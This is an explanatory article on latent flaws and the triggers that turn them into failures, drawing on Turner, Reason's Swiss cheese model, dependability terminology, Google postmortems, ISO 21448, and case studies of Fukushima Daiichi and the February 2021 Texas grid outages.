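# Triggers that unmask latent failures in engineered and social systems

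## Latent flaws and how disasters build up

A latent flaw is a defect in a design, a rule or an organisation that has not caused a failure under the conditions encountered so far. Suppose a hospital pharmacy prints its labels with a program that allows only three digits for the dose in milligrams. The hospital stocks no drug given in doses of 1,000 mg or more, so the program passes its acceptance tests and prints correct labels for nine years. Then the hospital adopts a drug prescribed at 1,200 mg. The program prints this as 120 mg, and a patient gets a tenth of the prescribed dose.

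The missing fourth digit is the latent flaw, and the new drug is the trigger, the change in conditions that turns a latent flaw into a failure. Nobody changed the program in those nine years, and daily tests on the hospital's own drug list would never have found the flaw.

### Turner's six stages

Until the late 1970s, the causes of technological disasters were a matter almost exclusively for engineers, as Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. The British sociologist Barry Turner helped change that by reading public inquiry reports. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the inquiries into three disasters: the slide of a colliery waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, a collision at the Hixon level crossing in 1968 and the fire at the Summerland leisure centre in 1973. His 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters* drew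 on British inquiries from an eleven-year span.

Barry Turner divided the course of a disaster into six stages, which are listed in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective of his work. The first is a notionally normal state, in which people share beliefs about the hazards around them and take precautions to match. The Aberfan disaster fits the six stages well. According to *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016), the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines, either failed to recognise the risk from spoil heaps or ignored it.

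Turner called the next stage the incubation period, when events that contradict those beliefs pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. For fifty years, the mine's waste was dumped on a ridge above the village, on sandstone with springs underneath, and those in charge ignored numerous warnings, according to the University of Oxford's profile of Iain McLean, a political scientist who worked through the archives. An earlier slide, from 1944, was still plainly visible on the mountainside. The official tribunal held that because the cause of that slide was unknown, nobody should have started new tipping without a complete survey, boreholes and proper drainage.

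The third stage is the precipitating event, which exposes what has built up and opens a gap in defences that people had thought secure. The fourth stage, the onset, follows at once. At Aberfan, the tip gave way and within minutes ran down onto the village school and killed 144 people, most of them children. The fifth stage is rescue and salvage, when people make quick, improvised changes to their beliefs about the danger. The sixth is a full readjustment of beliefs, usually through an inquiry, whose recommendations turn a messy problem into a tidy one that the culture can absorb.

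Turner also classified the reasons incubation goes unnoticed. People hold rigid beliefs, focus on a decoy problem that hides a larger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Rules become outdated, so staff break them without anyone commenting. And people are slow to fear the worst outcome, even when things have begun to go wrong.

Under the definition in the 1997 edition of the book, an event with a high death toll is a disaster only if it also involves the collapse of precautions that people had until then accepted as adequate. Turner's collaborator Nick Pidgeon completed that edition after Turner's death. UNESP's *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides, reproduces the definition.

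Turner thought such a collapse takes years because one person's mistake rarely wrecks something believed secure. To do that much damage, the person needs time and the resources of a large organisation whose members help unwittingly. An error near the top of a hierarchy reaches the people below as an instruction, and they carry it out in the same orderly way as their real work. Turner called the result an "anti-task". "Large-scale disasters need time, resources and organization if they are to occur", he wrote in a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes. He considered a string of random events most unlikely to provide all three.

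He also concluded that when so much has accumulated, the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant. This fits Aberfan, where the heap itself was growing, better than it fits the pharmacy, where the flaw was no worse in the ninth year than in the first. Only the arrival of the new drug distinguished the day of the pharmacy's failure from the days before it.

The evidence is also limited because, as Charles Perrow pointed out, accident investigations examine only systems that failed, never those with the same characteristics that did not. Perrow was an American sociologist best known for his theory of "normal accidents". Turner's reports show that disasters have long histories of ignored warnings, but not how many organisations ignore warnings for just as long and come to no harm.

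### Reason's latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished two kinds of human failure that bring systems down. Active failures are errors and rule-breaking that have an immediate bad effect, usually by people at the controls, such as pilots or train drivers. Latent failures are earlier decisions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger. People far from the controls, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, make most of these decisions.

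Reason gives quite ordinary examples of the atypical conditions that helped set off disasters. The night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger was unusually cold. Staff at Chernobyl ran a generator test just before the annual maintenance shutdown. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock at Zeebrugge left the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* trimmed nose-down.

The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing, so at least 92% were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. These figures are rough evidence that most root causes originate with people other than operators, since the reports cover one industry over two years and a "root cause" depends partly on where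 the investigator stops asking.

Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that live in a body and cause disease only when combined with something else, such as stress. He argued that nobody can foresee all the local triggers, though some "could and should be anticipated". But anyone with access and enough knowledge of the system can look for latent failures before an accident, so he wanted safety specialists to spend more effort on finding them and less on preventing active failures. On the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, he later changed the term to "latent conditions", because a decision that leaves a weakness behind may not have been an error at the time.

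The Swiss cheese model grew out of that collaboration. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to a pub in 1987, where Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air-safety bureau, proposed the cheese image in the early 1990s. In the best-known version, which Reason (2000) published in *Human error*, each slice is a defence and each hole a weakness in it. The holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because an accident needs holes in many slices to line up for a moment. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the American healthcare quality agency AHRQ, uses surgery on the wrong side of the body as its example. Its slices include the convention for marking left and right on X-rays, the surgeon's signature on the correct site when first meeting the patient, and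 a check of that mark against the records in the operating room.

It is unclear how much of this came from Turner. Reason's 1990 paper does not cite him, and the pathogen metaphor drew on Reason's two years of medical school. But Pidgeon told Le Coze that he and Reason had met in the 1980s, and Larouzee and Le Coze think Reason may have adapted Turner's incubation period into resident pathogens. In a later survey of the field, Reason put Turner first, credited him with the groundwork for understanding organisational breakdown, and called incubation Turner's most important concept. He thought Turner's attention to culture enriched the idea of latent conditions.

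Critics of the Swiss cheese model complain that nobody can say exactly what a hole is. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) showed an unlabelled picture of the model to healthcare quality professionals and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew it well. On average they agreed with his interpretation on 15.3 of 23 items, where guessing would give 11.5. Only 31% recognised an active error as one of the holes. Asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice, though both would work. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger had not validated the questionnaire, but people who think they know the model well should still have scored higher.

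Reason admitted in 1990 that the terms of his metaphor were "still unacceptably vague", and he later said he never meant the Swiss cheese picture to be a scientific model that a crucial experiment could test. Larouzee and Le Coze add that its looseness lets people from different professions discuss the same drawing. That is a fair defence of it as a teaching aid, but it doesn't help an investigator decide what counts as a hole.

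Hindsight is a harder problem, because anyone can find the latent flaws after an accident. Downer argues that the small faults that combine in a complex plant can't be distinguished beforehand from the countless other irregularities of normal operation. The safety theorist Sidney Dekker objects to looking backwards at all, partly because it creates bias. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, answers that hindsight distorts judgement when the aim is blame but is valuable when the aim is prevention, since it lets people see what those involved could not.

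Hopkins's answer works for accidents that have already happened, but it does not meet Reason's own stricter test. Reason wrote that the pathogen idea would be discredited, like the theory of accident-prone people, if investigators could identify latent failures only in retrospect. Meeting the test requires naming warning indicators in advance and then showing that they track accidents across many kinds of system. Reason worked on such indicators with a group that Shell funded from the late 1980s, but listing indicators is easier than showing that they track accidents.

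The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a different criticism, that the Swiss cheese model merely repeats the domino theory of the 1930s, in which each event knocks over the next. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classes both as "chain-of-event" models. Hopkins argues more convincingly that they differ. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last, whereas each hole in the cheese is only necessary for an accident, because any one defence would have prevented it by holding. He concedes in a footnote, however, that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest.

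### Fault, error and failure

Computer scientists have precise terms for describing latent flaws and their effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people often use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In the pharmacy, the three-digit field is the fault, the number 120 in the program's memory is the error, and the failure happens when the wrong label comes out.

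Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. If the system is the whole pharmacy, including its staff, the wrong label is only a fault, and someone may still catch it. Under these definitions, a service also fails if it meets a specification that did not adequately describe the system's purpose. The software therefore still fails even though its specification asked the programmer for three digits.

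A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. Activation means applying an input, called the "activation pattern", that makes a dormant fault active. In this example, the pattern is any dose of 1,000 mg or more. Most internal faults alternate between the two states, as this one does when the next prescription is for 500 mg. Most of the faults that remain in large software after development are much harder to catch because they need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests, and some faults show only when the load passes a certain level.

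An activation pattern is narrower than a trigger. The single prescription for 1,200 mg activates the fault, while the trigger is the hospital's decision to adopt the drug, after which such prescriptions keep coming. (The phrase "latent error" also needs care. In computing it means an error that is present but undetected; Reason at first used it for the early decisions that he later called latent conditions.)

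### Masking and common-cause failure

Suppose an experienced pharmacist reads every label, sees that 120 mg is absurd for this drug and adds the missing zero by hand. This is masking, in which another part of the system, or a habit of use, keeps a flaw from showing. The patients are safe, the hospital records no failure, and nobody repairs the program. Designers of fault-tolerant computers mask faults on purpose, but Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking alone will conceal a gradual and possibly fatal loss of the spare capacity that provides the protection. Practical designs therefore generally detect and report errors as well as masking them. A pharmacist who corrects labels without telling anyone masks the errors but doesn't report them, so the hospital doesn't find out how much it relied on her until after she retires.

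A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several safeguards that someone had counted as independent. For example, a nurse might compare each label with the patient's chart at the bedside as a second check. If the same program prints both, the chart will also show the incorrect 120, and the nurse will find no discrepancy.

How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether the two fail independently. If each fails 1 time in 100, the chance that both fail together is 1 in 100 multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. If they are independent, that second factor is also 1 in 100, so both fail 1 time in 10,000. If they always fail from the same cause, the second factor is 1, so both fail 1 time in 100, which is no better than having one safeguard.

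Partial overlap does nearly as much damage. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, while the rest are independent. Both then fail together about 1 time in 925, almost eleven times as often as the 1 in 10,000 expected if all their failures were independent. Adding a third safeguard with the same failure rate and the same exposure to the shared cause improves this only to about 1 in 999, compared with 1 in a million for three fully independent safeguards.

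For this reason Avižienis and colleagues accept identical backup channels as protection against hardware faults, assuming that components break independently, but not against design faults that the same input reliably activates. Design faults require channels that different people have designed and built separately. Testing the safeguards one at a time won't reveal a shared cause, because each fails 1 time in 100 with or without one. Past records may not reveal it either. Before the new drug arrived, the pharmacy's label and chart had never both been wrong for the same reason, so nine years of data would have supported the figure of 1 in 10,000.

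## What a trigger is and how triggers are classified

An investigator at the pharmacy could easily have recorded the cause as the three-digit field, the wrong label or the habit of testing only with drugs already in stock. All of these belong in the investigation, but only the new drug, the trigger, explains the timing of the failure.

### Trigger, flaw, symptom and root cause

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's engineers write up failures, describes an outage that is one of the clearest examples. Google keeps racks of machines in outside data centres to relay users' traffic. To retire a rack, an automated process lists its active machines and then erases the disks of the machines on the list. Once, the erasing succeeded but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again to find out why. By then the rack had no active machines, so the list was empty. The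 software treated the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had erased the disks of all such machines worldwide.

The latent flaw was the treatment of empty lists. The trigger was a second run on a rack that the process had already erased. The symptom, or visible sign of trouble, was slightly slower service, because users' connections went straight to Google's own data centres. Few users noticed during the two days it took to reinstall the machines. Nobody could have identified the flaw from the symptom alone, since many other faults slow a service down.

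"Root cause" is a looser term. Investigators generally use it for whatever made the failure possible, including the flaw, any missing safeguard and sometimes the working practices that let the flaw through. In this outage, it would include the weak limits on how fast the automation could take machines offline.

Google's standard postmortem form has separate entries for root cause and trigger. *Results of Postmortem Analysis* counts both in a sample of thousands of the company's reports from 2010 to 2017. The most common triggers were the release of new software (37%), a new configuration (31%) and a change in user behaviour (9%). The most common root causes were software (41%), failures in the development process (20%) and complex system behaviour (17%). A new release can introduce a flaw as well as expose an old one, so the 68% of outages triggered by new software or a new configuration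 may include some that involved no latent flaw.

Removing the trigger does not always end the failure. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 outages at 11 organisations in which systems stayed overloaded after the trigger had gone. In one of their examples, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, far more requests reach the database than it can handle. In over half of the outages, programs kept resending failed requests, which sustained the overload. To end such an outage, engineers usually have to cut the load.

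### How triggers change as a product ages

In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) reported what they described as the first data on how the mix of triggers changes after a product's release. They used "trigger" to mean a broad condition or activity that helps dormant faults surface, not the exact input that each fault needs. They also stressed that triggers and symptoms vary independently. Heavy load can make a system hang, crash or print the wrong answer, and so can an unusual hardware configuration.

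The product was an IBM operating system with several million lines of code, many customers and a reputation for dependability. Chillarege and Bassin read the reports of 2,770 faults that surfaced in customers' use over two years and assigned each fault to a trigger by hand. They then grouped the triggers by whether review, function testing or system testing should have caught the fault before release. Reviewers read the design and the code, function testers try out the product's commands, and system testers run the whole product under heavy load, on varied hardware and through crashes and restarts.

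Only 720 of the faults, about a quarter, had system-test triggers. Most surfaced under often mundane conditions that an earlier stage of testing should have covered, such as a customer mistyping a parameter or entering a short series of ordinary commands. Many in the industry had believed that the only faults to reach customers were those that slipped past system test, the last stage.

The timing of faults varied greatly by trigger. Faults in starting or restarting the system appeared at once, and errors in the documentation and trouble running customers' older programs also came early. Faults that showed up only alongside other new products peaked almost a year after release. Faults from heavy workloads did not appear until the second year, and those from hardware configurations were most likely to appear well into that year. Faults in recovering from errors turned up throughout. The number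 of faults with review triggers fell sharply after about a year while the number with system-test triggers stayed roughly level, so the share from system-test triggers grew.

Chillarege and Bassin suggest that customers did not push the system to its limits, or do most of their hardware upgrades, until the second year. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the fault reports and had no separate record of loads or upgrades. The study also covers only one product. Its customer base grew quickly after release, so there were fewer chances for anything to go wrong in the early months.

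Chillarege and Bassin's idea of a trigger is broader than a change in conditions, since it includes a customer entering one ordinary command. They also counted faults that appeared only alongside newer products with the review triggers, reasoning that a good reviewer would have anticipated them, although such faults are a clear example of changed surroundings. The figure of one quarter is therefore not an estimate of how often changed conditions were to blame.

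### Triggering conditions in road vehicles

Makers of automated cars use a closely related term, "triggering condition". The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which may be a gap in the specification or a limit on technical performance. A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever in that scene led to the mistake.

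Several conditions may have to combine to trigger a failure, and ISO notes that they can build up gradually. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), where SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. When the car meets a slower vehicle on a bend, it brakes too late and hits the vehicle.

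ISO also distinguishes misuse that can trigger a failure from misuse that only removes a chance to correct one. A driver who switches on a highway function in town, where the car does not react to a stop sign, has created a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car can no longer correct its steering, but sleeping cannot make the car steer wrongly, so it is not a triggering condition. Similarly, the retirement of a pharmacist who corrects labels would remove the masking but would not make the pharmacy's program print a wrong dose.

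Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found these definitions circular. ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour". Its diagrams present it as the result of an insufficiency that a triggering condition has activated, but it defines both "insufficiency" and "triggering condition" in terms of hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues would instead start from harm, then define a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Definitions of "flaw" and "trigger" could easily become circular too, if a flaw is whatever a trigger exposes and a trigger is whatever exposes a flaw. Starting from failure avoids this, because Avižienis and colleagues define failure without mentioning either term.

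A computer can check some triggering conditions directly. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) defines a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if running it exposes a gap that breaks a safety constraint at any moment before the scenario ends. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) offers a layered list for choosing what to simulate, which narrows, for example, from environmental conditions to weather, to snow, and to heavy snow.

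Such a list helps test engineers, but it doesn't explain why cars that were never driven in heavy snow are now being driven in it. The climate may have changed, or the manufacturer may have begun selling in a colder country. ISO's triggering condition is closer to the activation pattern, the particular input that makes a fault active, than to a trigger in the sense of a change.

### A simple model of testing and use

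The relation between the two can be quantified. Let F be the set of conditions under which a particular flaw makes a system fail. In the pharmacy, F contains every prescription for 1,000 mg or more. For the cruise control, it contains every bend with a slower vehicle ahead.

Before release, engineers try n cases. If each independently has probability p of falling in F, they miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After release, users present N cases from a different distribution, each with probability q of falling in F, so the expected number of failures is N × q. For cars, Putze and colleagues propose the term "occurrence" for q, the probability of encountering a triggering condition in operation.

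Suppose that p and q are both 1 in a million and that engineers run 10,000 tests. They have a 99% chance of missing the flaw. If people then use the system 10 million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. The engineers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. A system can therefore pass thorough testing and still fail every day. These numbers are illustrative, and real cases are rarely independent, since bad weather or a surge in traffic produces many similar cases at once.

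More tests help only if p is above zero, which it was not for tests on the pharmacy's own drug list.

In these terms, a trigger is any change, other than a change to the flaw itself, that raises N × q from almost zero to a level at which failures occur. ISO's triggering conditions are the members of F.

### The five classes

Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, say that a useful classification of software defects has a few mutually exclusive classes that together cover every defect. They also say that programmers should classify each defect by what they did to fix it, which they know, rather than by their opinion of where the development process went wrong. The equivalent for triggers is to classify them by what changed. Five kinds of change can raise N × q, though there may be others.

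In a **regime shift**, the conditions a system operates in change without any action by its owner. If a system is used 10 million times a day and the probability of failure per use, q, rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, failures increase from one every hundred days to ten a day.

**Reuse** occurs when the owner moves the system into a setting where q is higher. The arithmetic is the same as for a regime shift, but here someone makes a decision on a particular date and could run new tests first.

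**Scale and coupling.** The number of uses grows, or the parts become more closely linked. If q is 1 in a million, a system used 1,000 times a day fails about once in 1,000 days. At 10 million uses a day it fails about ten times a day, although each use is as safe as before. Closer links let failures in one part spread to others, so F for the whole system grows to include cases that used to cause only local trouble, even though the original flaw hasn't changed.

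An **adversary** would gain from the failure and so searches for F. An attacker who can try three million random cases has the same 95% chance of finding the flaw as a tester would, and can then repeat the successful case at will. A q estimated from ordinary use therefore does not indicate the risk. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks to another standard.

**Use feedback** occurs when people's responses to a system change the conditions it encounters. ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system's performance. For example, drivers who find a highway assistant reliable may therefore start using it in town, which raises q.

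These classes fit fairly well with a list that Avižienis and colleagues drew up for another purpose. Their list covers what surrounds a computer in use: the physical world, administrators, users, service providers, infrastructure and intruders. It has no counterpart to the scale and coupling class, which concerns the number of uses and links rather than who or what the system deals with.

Each boundary between classes has a question that usually settles it.

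| Boundary | Question | "Yes" points to |
|---|---|---|
| Regime shift or reuse | Did the owner choose to put the system into the new conditions? | Reuse |
| Regime shift or scale and coupling | Would the system have failed at its old size and with its old links? | Regime shift |
| Regime shift or use feedback | Would the conditions have changed if nobody had been using the system? | Regime shift |
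| Reuse or scale and coupling | Do the added copies or users do the same job in the same conditions as the old ones? | Scale and coupling |
| Reuse or use feedback | Did the new use begin with the owner's decision? | Reuse |
| Scale and coupling or use feedback | Did existing users start to behave differently? | Use feedback |
| Adversary or any other class | Did someone seek out the conditions because the failure itself would pay? | Adversary |

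The pharmacy's trigger was reuse, because the hospital decided to run its old program on a new drug. If national guidelines had instead raised the dose of a drug that the hospital already stocked, the trigger would have been a regime shift. The program would have printed the same wrong label, but the hospital would have made no decision of its own that could prompt a check.

A single event can act as a trigger in two ways. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, a model report from a handbook on running large computer systems, describes an imaginary Shakespeare search engine that goes down for 66 minutes after a new sonnet is discovered. Crowds of people search for a word that appears in the sonnet but in none of Shakespeare's other works. Each search for a word the engine can't find leaks a little of the system's resources, but such searches are normally too rare to matter. The discovery raised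 both N, the number of searches, and q, the share of them that hit the flaw. Even this model report lists heavy load under both root causes and trigger. In practice, Huang and colleagues found more than one trigger in 45% of their cases.

### Does the last event matter?

Classifying triggers may not be useful if Turner was right that the last error before a disaster matters little. He went further in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, writing that accidents and disasters can be meaningfully compared only by what happened during incubation.

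The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen strongly supported him. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traced the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge to decisions about the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. People in separate departments and firms had each tried to cut their own costs, and none of them could see how their decisions fitted together. A single human act was then enough to set off the accident. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises the argument as saying that if one "root cause" is removed, another will set off the accident later.

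The model also implies that the last event before a failure matters little. If a system fails ten times a day, preventing one failure delays the next by only 2.4 hours on average. But suppose it fails that often because use has grown from 1,000 to 10 million uses a day. Returning to the old level would cut failures to one in 1,000 days, so the kind of change that made triggering events frequent matters a great deal.

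The IBM data also suggest that triggers differ from one another, because restart faults and workload faults surfaced at different times. Turner himself later wrote that "some trigger event" brings the accumulated conditions together, which leaves open what kinds of trigger do so.

His objection is strongest where the flaw keeps growing, as the tip at Aberfan did. Rasmussen argued that companies under pressure to cut costs drift towards the limits of safe operation. In the model, this drift expands F until it includes the conditions of an ordinary working day, even if nothing outside the company changes.

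## Conditions move outside the range a system was built for

A system's design basis is the range of conditions its designers specified it should withstand, such as waves up to a given height or air down to a given temperature. A regime shift, the first of the five classes of trigger, moves conditions outside that range. It may last for decades, like a change in climate, or for an hour, like a flood.

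A system's actual limit can be higher or lower than its specified one. A bridge specified for 40-tonne lorries may carry 60 tonnes because its engineers added a margin, or collapse under 30 because the steel has rusted. A system may therefore survive an event "beyond the design basis", meaning one that exceeds the written specification, or fail well within that specification, as many power stations did in Texas in 2021.

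### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

In 1966, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received a permit for the first of six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. According to TEPCO, there was then no guideline on what size of tsunami a plant should withstand, so its engineers used the highest level on record. This was 3.122 m, which a tide gauge 50 km to the south had registered in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile.

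The International Atomic Energy Agency criticises TEPCO in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) for relying on records that covered only a few hundred years. Designers usually aim to protect a plant against natural events that recur about once in 10,000 years, which have a 0.4% chance of happening in its 40-year life. The highest wave in 400 years of records recurs roughly once in 400 years, so the chance of meeting one at least as high in 40 years is about 10%. In the 1960s, engineers commonly compensated for short records by assuming that an earthquake larger than any known in the region would strike at the nearest possible point. TEPCO made no such allowance, and it took the lack of recorded large earthquakes in the stretch of the Japan Trench facing the plant as a reason not to expect one.

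The site originally stood 30 to 35 m above the sea. TEPCO removed more than 20 m of soil and rock, then built Units 1 to 4 at 10 m and Units 5 and 6 at 13 m, with the seawater pumps at 4 m. The lower site made it cheaper to pump up seawater for cooling and let the builders rest the main buildings on firm rock. Even the pumps would be safe if no wave exceeded 3.122 m.

TEPCO later revised its estimate of tsunami height using a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. It obtained 5.7 m that year and 6.1 m in 2009, and it raised the pump motors, but the figure in the licence stayed at 3.122 m. The method still assumed no earthquake source opposite the plant. When TEPCO included a source there in a 2008 calculation, it obtained heights of up to 15.7 m. TEPCO asked the society to review the assumption and built no extra defences in the meantime.

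The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off all outside power to the plant, but the three operating reactors shut down automatically and all 12 available diesel generators started. The IAEA's summary volume confirms that the plant had responded as its designers intended up to this point. However, nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so the cooling systems still needed power.

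The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later and reached 4 to 5 m. The seawalls, which TEPCO had designed for 5.5 m, kept it out. About ten minutes after that, a second wave of 14 to 15 m came over the walls and disabled the plant in stages.

1. The water swamped the seawater pumps on the shore, which carried heat away from the reactors and from most of the diesel generators.
2. It ran into the basements, where most of the generators stood. Two air-cooled generators on a ground floor stayed dry, but their switchboards were in the basement below. Units 1 to 5 lost all their alternating current (AC), which drives the large pumps.
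3. Batteries supply direct current (DC) to the instruments and valve controls, and they should have lasted at least eight hours. In Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood put the DC supply out of action within 10 to 15 minutes.
4. In the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared, the operators could no longer read the pressure or water level in the reactors, or tell whether any cooling system was running.
5. Fire engines could inject water only if the pressure in a reactor was low, and the valves that release the pressure needed the control power that the flood had cut off.

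Unit 1 overheated first. Just before the flood, its operators had closed a valve to pause a cooling system called the isolation condenser, because it was cooling the reactor too fast. They tried to restart it some hours later but failed, probably because other valves had closed automatically when they lost control power. Damage to the core began four to five hours after the tsunami. Unit 3's batteries, on a mezzanine, stayed dry and lasted about two days, and its core began to melt after about 43 hours. In Unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran for some 68 hours without battery power or anyone controlling it, and the core began to melt at about 76 hours. Hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

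Nuclear plants rely on "defence in depth", a series of protective layers, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. The first keeps operation normal, the second corrects deviations, the third controls accidents, the fourth limits the damage once a core is in danger, and the fifth protects the public outside the plant. At Fukushima Daiichi, the flood struck the first three layers at once, and without instruments or control power the operators could not use the fourth in time. This was a common-cause failure because the layers, despite their different purposes, depended on the same low-lying pumps, switchboards and batteries.

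TEPCO had guarded well against the breakdown of any single part. Each unit had at least two diesel generators, and seven power lines served the site, although six came from the same substation. According to the IAEA, a comprehensive study of common-cause failures could have revealed the weakness, but nobody had done one. The emergency power supply still formally met the IAEA's own requirements at the time.

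The shaking also exceeded the design basis, so exceeding it was not enough by itself to cause the accident. At Unit 2, the strongest horizontal acceleration was about a quarter above even the value TEPCO had recalculated in 2008. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking had disabled the main safety systems, because Japanese engineers had left wide margins for earthquakes. Flooding, however, has what the IAEA calls a "cliff edge", since water just below a doorsill does no harm but a few centimetres more can fill the basement.

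The Onagawa plant, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, had an even lower design basis. In 1970, after a literature survey, its owner set the design tsunami for the first unit at only 2 to 3 m, but built the plant on ground 14.8 m high. The IAEA lists the 2011 tsunami there at 13.8 m, slightly above even the owner's 2002 estimate of 13.6 m. The high ground protected the plant, and the reactors shut down safely.

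### Texas, February 2021

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, the operators of the Texas grid had nine minutes to prevent a probable collapse. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the episode in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (FERC and NERC, 2021). Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units across Texas and the south central United States had 4,124 outages, failed starts or cuts in maximum output. Frozen equipment caused 44% of these, and fuel problems, mostly natural gas shortages, caused 31%. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 21% and also became more common as the temperature fell.

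Temperatures fell to −14 °C in Austin and −12 °C in Houston. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was short an average of 34,000 MW of generation for over two days. That shortfall was nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand, and about the output of 34 large nuclear reactors.

Demand also exceeded ERCOT's forecast for an extreme winter peak, which was 14.3% too low. Like TEPCO's first tsunami estimate, the forecast was based on a record with few extreme events. Most recent winters in Texas had been mild, so the data hardly showed how steeply demand climbs in severe cold, when many southern homes switch on electric resistance heaters.

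When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of a grid's alternating current falls, and relays disconnect power stations if it stays too low for too long. That night, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected after nine minutes below the threshold, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off 1,000 MW of customers at 1:20 a.m. and another 1,000 MW soon afterwards, but more power stations failed and the frequency kept falling. Further cuts brought it back above the threshold after a little over four minutes.

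By that evening, ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, and it kept some cuts in place for nearly three days. Neighbouring grids in the same cold front cut only 3,418 MW between them, partly because they could import nearly 13,000 MW from warmer regions to the east. ERCOT's links to other grids can carry little more than 1,000 MW.

The power cuts were supposed to rotate so that no household would be without electricity for long. But the cuts were so large that utilities ran out of neighbourhoods to rotate them through, because they had to spare hospitals and other critical users and hold at least a quarter of the load in reserve for automatic disconnection. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. At least 210 died, most in connection with the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

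#### The loop between gas and electricity

Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and gas-fired power stations need gas. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical users, so when ERCOT ordered cuts to save the grid, some utilities switched off facilities that supplied fuel to power stations. This worsened the electricity shortage.

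The cold started the gas shortage, and this loop made it worse. Of the gas-fired units that ran short of fuel, 60% had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before ERCOT ordered any cuts. The wells had begun to freeze a week earlier, and icy roads kept crews from repairing them or draining their tanks. Over the whole period, loss of power accounted for about 23% of the fall in gas production. Some of the power loss came from storm damage to power lines, and FERC and NERC could not determine how much came from the deliberate cuts. On the day gas production was lowest, freezing and bad weather caused 44.5% of the losses and loss of power caused about 21%.

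#### Units that failed inside their stated limits

Each generating unit has a stated design temperature, the coldest air in which it is supposed to run. In 81% of the outages caused by freezing, the air was warmer than this limit. The affected units had a combined capacity of about 63,000 MW.

The figure needs careful reading because units could fail more than once and the temperature was still dropping when many of them did. About half of the units that froze experienced temperatures below their limit at some point in those two weeks, so some of them may have failed before it got that cold. The more damaging result is that the other half froze even though the weather, at least in temperature, never went beyond their stated limit.

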